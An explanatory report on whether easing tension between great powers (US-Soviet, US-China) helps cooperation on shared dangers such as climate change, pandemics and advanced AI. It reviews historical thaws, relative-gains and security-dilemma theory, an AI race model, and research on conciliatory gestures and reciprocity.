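# Great-power détente and cooperation on global risks such as AI and climate change

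## What is détente, and what is it supposed to make possible?

Détente is an easing of tension between powers that remain rivals. The word is French for "relaxation," and it entered diplomacy around 1912, when France and Germany tried without success to calm their relations. The term most often refers to the years from 1969 to 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, traded more and docked two spacecraft in orbit, while each kept thousands of warheads aimed at the other.

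Détente might also help governments handle dangers other than war. A pandemic, a warming climate or a dangerous AI system can harm every country, and the governments with the most power to act are often rivals. If rivals cooperate on such dangers during a détente, the good relations may have produced the cooperation, because governments that fear each other less can work together more safely. Or fear of a shared danger may have produced both, because a bad enough scare can push leaders to cooperate and to calm the relationship at the same time, without either causing the other. A government that accepts the first explanation should try to improve the relationship, while one that accepts the second should probably try to show its rival how serious the danger is.

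### Détente and its neighbors

On September 19, 1974, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that détente was a search for a more constructive relationship with the Soviet Union, "a continuing process, not a final condition" (Department of State, 1974). He expected the two countries to compete for the foreseeable future, and he wanted a policy that would serve peace whatever Soviet leaders intended, by resisting pressure and answering moderate behavior with conciliation. Many in Washington hoped that détente would change the Soviet Union at home as well as abroad, but Soviet leaders took it to concern only foreign policy.

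In a rapprochement, which goes deeper than détente, former adversaries establish cordial relations, as Britain and France did from 1904, when the Entente Cordiale settled their colonial disputes. The political scientist Charles Kupchan describes a further stage, "stable peace," in the Council on Foreign Relations' excerpt from his book *How Enemies Become Friends*. States at that stage demilitarize their relations and take it for granted that they will settle any dispute peacefully. Kupchan uses "rapprochement" differently, for the earliest stage, in which states merely coexist in peace, according to the Wilson Center's notice of the book's launch. That is closer to what most diplomats mean by détente.

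An alliance is a commitment to fight on the same side, and allies need not be friendly. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies against Germany from 1941 to 1945 and became adversaries within a few years. Arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons, may be part of détente. Kissinger listed it as one element, alongside a statement of principles, political talks and economic relations. Rivals can also negotiate over weapons while relations are bad, so an arms treaty doesn't prove that relations have improved.

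### Other terms in the debate

Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, written to advise philanthropic donors, defines great powers as states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals. There is no agreed list, but the United States plainly qualifies, with about 39 percent of the world's military spending in 2020, and so does China, with about 13 percent. Russia accounted for only about 3 percent and qualifies mostly because of its nuclear arsenal.

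A global risk is a danger that crosses borders and that no single power can remove alone. Infectious disease is the standard example. In *Major Power Rivalry and the Management of Global Threats*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, Bruce Jones (2021) recalls that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called such dangers "problems without passports." Jones cautions that the powers may not have the same interest in removing a global danger. Russia's economy would collapse if the world quickly stopped buying oil and gas, so climate policy is a greater threat to Vladimir Putin's government than climate change is.

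Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. Kissinger told the Senate that progress in one area added momentum in others, and that a Soviet Union with a stake in a network of agreements would see more clearly what it would lose by returning to confrontation. Linkage can also work as a condition or a threat. In April 2021, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that more climate cooperation was possible if "the United States no longer interferes in China's internal affairs."

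The opposite practice is to negotiate over a shared danger separately from other disputes. John Kerry, the US climate envoy, attempted this in the same month. He acknowledged the human rights concerns and geopolitical differences with China, but argued that they should not impede a partnership on climate.

Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Agreements without it can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 during the best-known thaw of the Cold War, had no inspection system. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* recounts that the Soviet Union signed it and then went on developing biological weapons for decades.

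### The thaws

Most of the evidence comes from seven periods. The dates are approximate, and some accounts start the last US-Soviet thaw in 1984.

| Powers | Period | How it began and ended |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union | Mid-1950s | The leaders met at Geneva in 1955; Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 |
| US and Soviet Union | 1963 to 1968 | Followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962; the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 |
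| US and Soviet Union | 1969 to 1979 | President Richard Nixon took office; the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 |
| US and Soviet Union | 1985 to 1991 | Mikhail Gorbachev came to power; the Soviet Union dissolved |
| US and China | From 1971 | Kissinger traveled secretly to Beijing; full diplomatic relations followed in 1979, and rivalry hardened again in the late 2010s |
| US and China | 2023 to 2024 | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023; a tariff war broke out in early 2025 |
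| US and China | 2025 to 2026 | The two governments agreed a truce in the tariff war, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 |

These periods differ greatly in depth. The US-China opening of the 1970s grew into something like rapprochement, while the mid-1950s thaw mostly improved the tone of relations. Kissinger called the earlier "spirits" of Geneva and other summits short-lived, and thought the thaw of his own time was new in its duration, scope and intensity of consultation. But four years into that thaw, during the Middle East war of October 1973, US forces went on their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis.

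### What détente is supposed to make possible

Kissinger also made an early version of the claim that détente helps with shared dangers. He told the senators that all nations, whatever their ideology, faced problems of energy, growth, food supply, the oceans and the environment. At a minimum, he argued, less tension would let Western countries devote more money and thought to these problems, and Cold War quarrels would obstruct international organizations less. East and West might also collaborate directly, and he pointed out that energy, health, science and environmental protection were already on the US-Soviet agenda.

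This is more than one claim. A country can spend less on arms and more on disease research without its rival's help, but a joint program needs both countries. Later writers have mostly argued about joint programs, and they give four different accounts of how rivalry and cooperation are connected.

One view is that great powers must ease their rivalry before they can do much about shared risks. In a July 2021 letter, Friends of the Earth (2021) and more than forty other US groups, including the Sunrise Movement and 350 Action, urged Biden and Congress to give up an antagonistic approach to China and put diplomacy first for the sake of the climate. *45+ Groups Say 'Future of Our Planet Depends on Ending New Cold War'* (National Priorities Project, 2021) reports their argument that hostile rhetoric in Washington was damaging the relationships that bold climate action needs. Senator Bernie Sanders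 has made a similar case about pandemics. The Stimson Center's *Great Powers Have Lost the Plot* (2024) argues that the major powers can continue unbridled confrontation or cooperate against existential threats, "but not both."

Supporters of separate tracks deny that the choice is so stark. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* summarizes a joint project of two Washington research institutes that drew on Cold War case studies. The project starts from the observation that past rivals collaborated where it squarely served their national interests. Kerry's climate diplomacy rested on the same idea. Jones thinks the approach can work as long as relations stay short of outright enmity, but he prefers a tougher version modeled on Cold War arms control, in which negotiators assume distrust and insist on independent verification. In *The center cannot hold* (2021),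 an essay reprinted by the magazine Majalla, Thomas Wright also wants cooperation under rivalry, with a coalition of willing states as a backup for when China does not cooperate.

A third group expects the reverse, that joint work will improve relations, a claimed effect known as spillover. Jones disputes it, but says that before COVID-19 many expected the need to tackle shared threats to soften rivalry and provide "ballast" when tensions rose. The Quincy Institute, which favors restraint in US foreign policy, holds a version of this view. Its *Common Good Diplomacy* proposes joint action on climate change, development in poorer countries and reform of international institutions, partly for the direct benefits. The institute also expects such work to keep competition within agreed rules, making a slide into zero-sum conflict less likely.

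Others favor competition. Erickson and Collins (2021), in *Competition with China Can Save the Planet*, argue that pressure will do more than partnership to cut Chinese emissions. They expect that proactive negotiation would lead Beijing to demand unacceptable concessions and then fail to deliver. In a passage that Rice University quotes, they write that only a united climate coalition could bring China to productive talks, and that "only the bottom line" will persuade it to cut emissions seriously. This coalition would be made up of industrial democracies, with domestic carbon taxes as a main tool. Colgan and Miller (2022), in *The rewards of rivalry*, also think competition could spur climate progress, and they see it as a contest between two rival hierarchies of states as well as between two countries.

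These positions overlap. Wright's backup coalition borrows from the case for pressure, and Kissinger's linkage combined an easing of tension with the hope that each agreement would help the next. But they imply different historical patterns. If easing must come first, cooperation on disease, weapons and climate should grow during thaws and shrink when relations sour. If cooperation can proceed on a separate track, there should be examples of serious joint work when relations were at their worst. If cooperation spills over, relations should improve after joint projects and because of them, though the causal link is harder to show than the sequence. If pressure works, there should be cases where a rival changed course because its existing policy had begun to harm its interests.

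Shared fear makes all of these tests harder to interpret. The thaw that began in 1963 closely followed a nuclear crisis, so any cooperation in the next few years may have resulted from better relations or from the fear the crisis caused.

### Why researchers on catastrophic risk care

*Risks from Great Power Conflicts* (Tse, 2018) compares great-power conflict to tobacco. Smoking raises the odds of many fatal diseases, and hostility between great powers may similarly raise the odds of several catastrophes at once. Researchers who study threats to civilization as a whole call such a condition a risk factor.

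Stephen Clare's *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022) develops the idea in more detail. It distinguishes three pathways from great-power tension to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

1. Tension makes other risks worse, even if no one fires a shot. Hostile governments find it harder to coordinate against pandemics or climate change, and they are more willing to rush dangerous technologies into development for fear of falling behind.
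2. A war is itself the catastrophe. World War II killed about 3 percent of the world's population, so a war that caused extinction would have to be some thirty times as severe. Nuclear weapons or some future weapon might make that possible.
3. A war combines with something else. Humanity survives the fighting but is left so weak that a later disaster, such as a pandemic, finishes the job.

Clare put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35 percent, and the chance of an existential disaster resulting from such a war at 1 to 2 percent. These are rough personal estimates, and he expected further research to change some of the inputs tenfold. In his later profile for 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by war over the next century at 0.05 to 2 percent.

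Détente could matter to all three pathways, since a calmer relationship presumably makes war less likely. But it affects shared dangers through the first, the tension pathway, where the estimates are weakest. The earlier study for Founders Pledge attributed most of the long-term risk to failures of cooperation and to emerging technologies such as advanced AI. By 2022 Clare had left the tension pathway out of his numerical model because he was too uncertain about how it worked. He still expected tension to hamper cooperation, but he also saw ways it could reduce risk. A divided world tries a wider variety of policies, which makes it somewhat less likely that everyone will make the same mistake, and frightened governments may invest in defenses that also help against accidents.

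## Why does rivalry get in the way of action on shared dangers?

Political scientists have proposed several mechanisms that might explain Clare's tension pathway, and détente would probably weaken some of them while leaving others alone.

Explanations usually start from the fact that no world government exists to enforce bargains between states. As Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, states therefore cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Scholars call this lack of a central authority "anarchy", which does not imply chaos and applies to friendly and hostile states alike.

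### Free riding

A free rider enjoys a benefit and leaves others to pay for it. Suppose each of ten countries can spend $1 billion on watching for new diseases, and each billion produces $3 billion of benefit, which all ten share equally. A country that pays gets back only $300 million from its own spending, so it does better if it lets the other nine pay. If all ten reason this way, none of them spends anything, and each misses the net gain of $2 billion it would have had if all had paid.

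Free riding doesn't depend on hostility. The United States has complained for decades that its European allies spend too little on their common defense. So détente can't end free riding, and two governments on excellent terms might still do too little about the climate. Size helps more than good relations, because a larger country receives more of the benefit of its own spending. A country that received half of the benefit in this example would get back $1.5 billion for every billion it spent, and would pay even if no one else did.

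Distrust may even reduce free riding. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019) models enemies who join forces against a common threat. Because the partners distrust each other, they commit more resources in advance and free ride less, which makes them more likely to win. It's doubtful that this carries over to climate change, because closing a coal plant doesn't protect a country against a treacherous ally, as raising an army does to some extent.

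Governments may free ride on their friends' efforts too, but rivals are more likely to withhold help as leverage. The Wilson Center's *Geostrategic Competition and Climate Change* explains this with a distinction from the political theorist Arnold Wolfers. "Possession goals" concern a state's own interests, such as territory or trade, while "milieu goals" concern the wider conditions in which all states live. A government that treats the climate as a milieu goal wants emissions to fall everywhere. Its rival may see that eagerness as a chance to win something on another issue, such as Taiwan, so linking the two issues puts the government more worried about the climate at a disadvantage.

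### Relative gains

Relative gains are what a state gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. The best-known argument that they matter comes from Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, sets out the reasoning. Under anarchy, a state's security ultimately depends on its capabilities compared with those of others, so its basic aim is to stop others from getting ahead. So it may turn down a deal that would benefit it greatly if it expects its partner to benefit more.

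Grieco expressed this as a formula for the value, U, that a state places on a deal:

U = V − k(W − V)

Grieco held that a state cares about its own gain from cooperation and also about the gap between that gain and its partner's. He thought this was always true, even between allies.

Suppose a deal gives country A a gain of 6 and country B a gain of 10, while no deal gives both 0. Let k be the weight a country gives to the gap between its own gain and the other's. The gap is 4, so the deal is worth 6 − 4k to A, which accepts only if its k is below 1.5. B gets the larger share, so the gap makes the deal more attractive to B, which accepts however much weight it gives the gap.

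Now suppose the deal would prevent a disaster, and without it each side loses 20. The losses are equal, so there is no gap, and having no deal is worth −20 to A at any k. A accepts if 6 − 4k is greater than −20, which is true when k is below 6.5. A government with a k of 4 would therefore reject the first deal and accept the second, even though the terms are the same and it trusts its rival no more than before.

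Lieshout criticized Grieco for neglecting to compare a deal with what happens if states fail to cooperate. Lieshout's example is a state that hates to see its ally gain far more from an alliance, but joins anyway because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it.

Both explanations of why cooperation accompanies détente fit this arithmetic. Détente lowers k, and a larger shared danger makes any given k matter less. The Open University's *China and the USA* makes the first point without algebra, saying that relative gains count for more when a state faces a powerful and antagonistic rival and for less when the other state seems less threatening. An agreement between two rivals doesn't by itself show whether k fell or the shared danger grew.

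A shared danger has this effect on both sides only if it threatens them about equally. Suppose that without a deal, A would lose 20 but B only 5. B would then end up 15 ahead of A, so having no deal is worth −5 + 15k to B, while the deal is worth 10 + 4k. If B's k is above about 1.4, B prefers the disaster because it hurts A more. This case resembles Jones's point about Russia and climate policy.

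B could also offer A better terms. The deal produces a total of 16, and if the countries can transfer gains between them, an even split of 8 each satisfies both at any k. Concern about relative gains then narrows the range of acceptable terms but doesn't eliminate it. If both sides have a k of 1, A's share can be anything from about 5.3 to 10.7. At a k of 5, it must be between about 7.3 and 8.7, which leaves negotiators much less room for error or domestic demands. If each side loses 20 without a deal, the range at a k of 5 widens to between about 5.5 and 10.5.

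In a talk, *Risks From Great-Power Competition*, Carnegie Mellon University political scientist Dani Nedal argues that heightened competition makes governments pay more attention to who gains more from a deal, so they can fail to reach agreements that would benefit everyone. He adds that urging leaders to think about the long term may backfire, because a leader who looks far ahead may also think harder about what a rival could do with its advantage.

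### When relative gains stop mattering

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. He found that they matter much less if the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still if there are more than two competitors.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a teaching essay, gives typical payoffs in which each side loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 10 and the defector loses nothing. Some shared dangers don't have this structure. Two navies that want to avoid collisions need to agree on a rule of the road, and neither gains much by breaking it.

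The number of states matters because a state that rejects a deal with one rival may fall behind the others that sign. Climate change and disease involve many countries, so Snidal's result suggests that relative gains should be a modest obstacle there. Nuclear weapons in the Cold War were closer to a contest between two states, as the most advanced AI is today. Snidal thought that relative gains could still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states matter far more than the rest.

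Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, built a simple game-theoretic model in which states' concern about a rival gaining more than they do follows from the constraints they face. Other scholars had mostly treated this concern as a preference that states either have or lack. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares Powell's idea to how economists explain firms. They assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopolist or has many competitors, and they attribute differences in its behavior to differences in the market. Similarly, a state should worry about its rival's extra gain when the rival could use that gain to threaten it, and worry less when any war would ruin both countries.

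Powell treats k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, as something to explain, and this changes what we should expect from détente. A summit that improves the tone of relations may leave k almost unchanged if each side's forces are as threatening as before. A stable military balance may keep k low even while the two governments are hostile to each other.

A more optimistic reply to Grieco is that states deal with each other repeatedly. If the two sides in the prisoner's dilemma above play three rounds, each loses 15 if both always defect, but only 3 if both always cooperate. A state that expects to need its partner next year therefore has a reason to keep its word this year. However, the essay points out that this reason disappears if one side can eliminate the other in the first round. Repetition should therefore help more with yearly emissions targets than with a weapon that might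 decide a conflict at once.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants an advantage over the other. One builds missiles because it is afraid. Its neighbor cannot see that fear is the motive, so it builds missiles too, and both become less safe. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Jervis (1978) asked in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others.

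Part of his answer used the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting the other. It is also more likely when mutual cooperation pays well, when mutual failure does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. A larger shared danger increases the harm from mutual failure, while détente mostly raises each side's expectation that the other will cooperate, so the two explanations again predict more cooperation for different reasons.

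The other part concerned weapons. The dilemma eases when defense has the advantage over offense, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A fort in a mountain pass, for example, protects the country behind it but can't be used to invade another. The worst case is a technology that favors the attacker and looks the same whether its owner plans to attack or defend. Jervis traced both conditions to geography and technology. Détente doesn't change those, but it can change how a government interprets an ambiguous act, especially if the rival has also sent a costly signal of good intentions.

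Many precautions against shared dangers can look like preparations for an attack. A laboratory that grows deadly viruses to test vaccines needs much of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory, and the secret Soviet biological weapons program showed that signing a treaty doesn't prove a country's laboratories are peaceful. A hostile government may therefore see a rival's defensive work on disease as a threat and respond with secret work of its own.

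*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that advanced AI may be a bad case by both of Jervis's tests. AI "escapes easy counting," unlike planes or missiles, and estimates of what a system can do are often wrong, so two governments could disagree about who is ahead and both enter a war expecting to win. Some analysts also fear that AI will favor attackers, perhaps by finding the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. They don't think China is yet bent on a race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking one.

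### Secrets

Verification could ease the security dilemma, but it requires governments to show their rivals things they would rather hide. An inspector who counts missiles may also learn where they are, and a mobile launcher survives mainly because the enemy can't find it. A government may therefore refuse inspections even though it intends to keep the agreement, and its rival can't easily tell that refusal from an attempt to cheat.

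Technical help carries a similar risk. Engineers who show a rival how to prevent an accidental detonation may reveal how their own warheads work. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has examined this problem in the sharing of nuclear safety technology. The rival may also be more willing to deploy a safer weapon. In public health, a government that promptly reports an outbreak may expose the weakness of its hospitals or invite a travel ban.

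Agreements on AI are probably harder to verify without exposing secrets. Inspectors could count chips or visit data centers without learning much about the software. But to check that a developer had limited what a model can do, or tested it in a certain way, they might need access to the model itself. The model is what a company most wants to keep from competitors, and its government may want to keep it from foreign spies.

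Détente helps here only up to a point, because secrets can stay sensitive after good relations end. The American Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970, early in the best-known US-Soviet thaw, and is still in use, so details shared then could still matter now. A cautious official has to consider what the rival could do with the information after relations sour again.

### A race between rival developers

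Besides keeping rivals from acting together, rivalry can make each side more careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem for AI. The model also applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

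A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The simplest version of the model assumes that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. We can consider what happens if one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

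1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Beating a rival that would otherwise have won is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s in either case and the team prefers its own success by e. The cut therefore brings an expected gain of εse/µ.
3. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. The gain and the cost balance when s = µ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

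With two teams and a µ of 1, complete enmity leads to a safety level of one half, and so a 50 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. With five teams, the same fall in enmity cuts the risk only from 80 to 60 percent. Having more competitors makes this race more dangerous, although in Snidal's analysis it makes cooperation easier.

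Lower enmity also reduces the risk when teams know more, but the reduction is smaller. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams when µ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Knowing how rivals are progressing makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A leader can be careful if it knows it is far ahead, but has a strong reason to skimp on safety if a rival is close behind. This complicates arms control because each side would learn from verification how the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their capabilities secret when enmity is high, but they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

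The outcome also depends on µ, the importance of skill. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by taking risks. If µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to abandon precautions, and modest improvements in relations would hardly help.

The enmity parameter also depends on how bad the teams think a disaster would be, not just on ill will. Suppose a team values its own success at 10, and both a rival's success and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 1. If it then learns that a disaster would be far worse, at −10, a rival's success lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so its enmity falls to 0.5, even though it likes its rival no better than before. In the simplest two-team race, that change alone takes the risk of disaster from 50 percent to zero. Fear of the danger can therefore reduce the risk just as détente can, at least among teams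 that understand the danger.

### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. They assume that every team feels the same enmity toward every other, knows exactly how risky its choices are, and moves straight to the equilibrium without reacting to events along the way. The assumption about risk may be the most important, because a team that wrongly believes its AI is safe will take too few precautions however friendly its rivals are.

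In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the idea that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) Supporters of racing, they write, seem to assume that each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They reply that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and makes the rival more likely to race. They allow that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but think such certainty implausible. If they are right, each side mainly needs reassurance that the other will hold back, and détente could do more good than the prisoner's dilemma implies.

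Both Grieco's formula and the race model assume that each competitor is a single decision-maker with fixed aims. In his notes, Grieco cites many studies that dispute this because bureaucratic politics, small-group dynamics and leaders' psychology also affect what states do. A defense ministry may have a much higher k than an environment ministry in the same government. A president may want a deal that domestic opponents can make too politically damaging, as US climate negotiators found when critics at home attacked their talks with China.

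Grieco's formula leaves out private firms. The teams in the race model could be firms, but the model includes no government that could impose safety rules on them or pay for precautions. Firms can also influence how hostile a government is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies such as OpenAI have opposed particular regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that these would hurt the United States in its race with China. A company that benefits from lighter rules has a reason to stress the rivalry whatever China is doing. American AI companies also compete with one another, and better relations between Washington and Beijing would not end that race unless the governments took the opportunity to restrain their firms.

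## When do rival powers ease their tension?

In the AI race model, enmity is a number that each team brings to the contest, and nothing in the model explains where that number comes from. Researchers who study why rivals come to fear each other less have proposed six main conditions:

1. A frightening crisis shows both governments how close they are to a disaster that neither wants.
2. Military stalemate or rough parity convinces each side that it can't win the competition.
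3. Economic strain makes the competition harder to afford.
4. A common adversary gives both governments something more urgent to worry about.
5. A new leader takes office who has no stake in the old policy.
6. Leaders have enough room at home to conciliate a rival without losing power.

When a crisis brings rivals closer, shared fear could explain both the reduced tension and their cooperation on global risks. A common adversary or a new leader could ease tension without any shared danger. Stalemate is harder to classify, because a nuclear stalemate is itself frightening.

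Researchers don't always agree on whether a given condition helps or hinders an easing of tension. Goldfien (2025) points out in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that parity may make further competition look futile, but inequality may also help, because a concession is then less likely to shift the balance of power. Goldfien and many others in this field call any initial improvement in working relations a "rapprochement," so their findings cover détente as well as the deeper change.

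### How a crisis changes minds

A crisis can also harden a rivalry, so something else has to happen before tension eases. *Shocks, Expectancy Revision, and the De-escalation of Protracted Conflicts* (Rasler, 2000) combines five elements that roughly form a sequence. A political shock, such as a war or an economic collapse, disrupts the usual policy. Leaders then revise their expectations of the adversary, or of what more conflict would bring. A "policy entrepreneur," a leader willing to take risks for a new approach, makes an offer. The other side reciprocates, and pressure from outside powers, the fifth element, may push it to do so.

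Rasler tested this on Israeli-Palestinian relations from 1979 to 1998, using statistics on reported events and a study of how shocks affected the main decision-makers. She later applied a similar argument to rivalries between states in *How Rivalries End* (2013), written with William Thompson and Sumit Ganguly.

Most crises probably fail to produce a thaw because leaders don't revise their expectations in a way that favors détente. A leader who concludes from a near-war that the rival backs down under pressure, for example, has revised his expectations in a way that makes détente less likely. De-escalation may also be temporary. Large-scale violence between Israelis and Palestinians resumed in September 2000, about two months before Rasler's article appeared.

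### Small steps, and the test of 1963

Someone has to make the first offer, and in a bitter rivalry each side waits for the other. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), by the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn, and an article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an Oregon magazine, explain how it would work:

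1. A government announces a conciliatory move in public, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to reciprocate in some form.
2. It makes the move without waiting for a promise. The move is small enough to reverse, but large enough for the rival to see that something has changed.
3. If the rival responds with a comparable move, the government makes a bigger one.
4. If the rival doesn't respond, the government keeps trying for a considerable time with other limited moves, in fields such as science and trade as well as weapons.

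In "The Kennedy Experiment," the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the events of 1963 as a test of this idea. On June 10, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests followed in August. Bunn adds that both sides cut their defense budgets, production of bomb material and front-line troops in Central Europe.

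The exchange stalled in the autumn, partly, Etzioni thought, because it had worked too well. The Soviets had begun making offers of their own, so Washington had to respond or spoil the improved relations. Public hopes were rising faster than the administration liked, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching.

It isn't clear that Kennedy was trying out Osgood's GRIT theory. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he himself had heard of GRIT only many years later, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. A bigger problem is that Kennedy spoke less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the same gestures might have achieved nothing in 1961. Etzioni could trace how each side answered the other, but he couldn't separate the effect of the gestures from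 that of the crisis.

### How large must a gesture be?

Most of the gestures of 1963 required little sacrifice, and neither side gave up anything that would have limited its later options. A hostile government could have made the same gestures to make its rival less wary, so it's not obvious why they should have reassured anyone. Kydd (2000) used a mathematical model to work out when a gesture can reassure. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation.

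A simplified example shows how this limits the size of the gesture. Suppose a state would lose c by closing some military bases. With probability p, its rival is trustworthy and will lower its guard if the gesture convinces it. That response is worth 10 to a trustworthy state, which gains years of cooperation, but only 6 to an untrustworthy state, which gets one chance to take advantage before the rival rearms.

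- A trustworthy state closes the bases if c is less than 10p.
- An untrustworthy state closes the bases if c is less than 6p.
- The gesture is therefore convincing only if c lies between 6p and 10p.

If p is 0.5, the gesture has to expose the state making it to a loss of between 3 and 5. Either kind of state would risk a loss of 1, so a gesture that small wouldn't distinguish them, and a loss of 8 is too dangerous even for a trustworthy state. If an untrustworthy state valued the rival's lowered guard at 12 instead of 6, no gesture would work, because the untrustworthy state would accept any loss that a trustworthy one would. A weapon that could decide a conflict in a single strike might create that situation, since one chance to take advantage would then be very valuable.

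The range also changes with p. When p is only 0.2, a gesture that gives up between 1.2 and 2 is enough, because even a modest step is risky when the rival is probably hostile. This supports Osgood's advice to start small. As confidence grows, either kind of state can safely take small steps, so a rival can no longer use them to tell the two kinds apart. A government then has to take larger steps, as Osgood also advised.

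Scholars disagree about whether states can find such a gesture in practice, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe in a study that tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. Offensive realists argue that states have to assume the worst about each other's intentions, so even two peaceful states end up in conflict. Their opponents reply that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be credible but not so much that it is too dangerous to make. In the example, the two sides would disagree about how much an untrustworthy state could gain if its rival lowered its guard.

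Kydd applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose gestures grew over time. In 1985 Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States declined to join him. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would hardly have done that.

### Do rivals respond in kind?

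Osgood's steps can succeed only if governments tend to reciprocate. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) looked for this pattern among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. They used three sets of "events data," which are records of reported acts between governments, such as threats and trade agreements, that can each be scored as cooperative or hostile. They then used vector autoregression, a statistical method, to estimate how much of each country's behavior followed from its own past behavior and how much from what the other two had recently done.

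According to the summary in *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010), the U.S., Soviet and Chinese governments all tended to answer cooperation with cooperation and showed strong inertia. None became more cooperative after hostile treatment. A related article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1991), describes this pattern as a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity.

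The absence of cooperative responses to hostility somewhat weakens the case for pressure. But the method detects fairly quick reactions, so it could miss cooperation that came after a twenty-year arms race had exhausted a rival.

Rajmaira and Ward, whose 1990 study Crescenzi and colleagues also describe, used similar data but found no short-term reciprocity among the same three powers. In their account, each pair of countries had a normal level of conflict or cooperation, and relations drifted back to it after a crisis or a friendly gesture. If they are right, a single gesture has little lasting effect unless something also changes that normal level.

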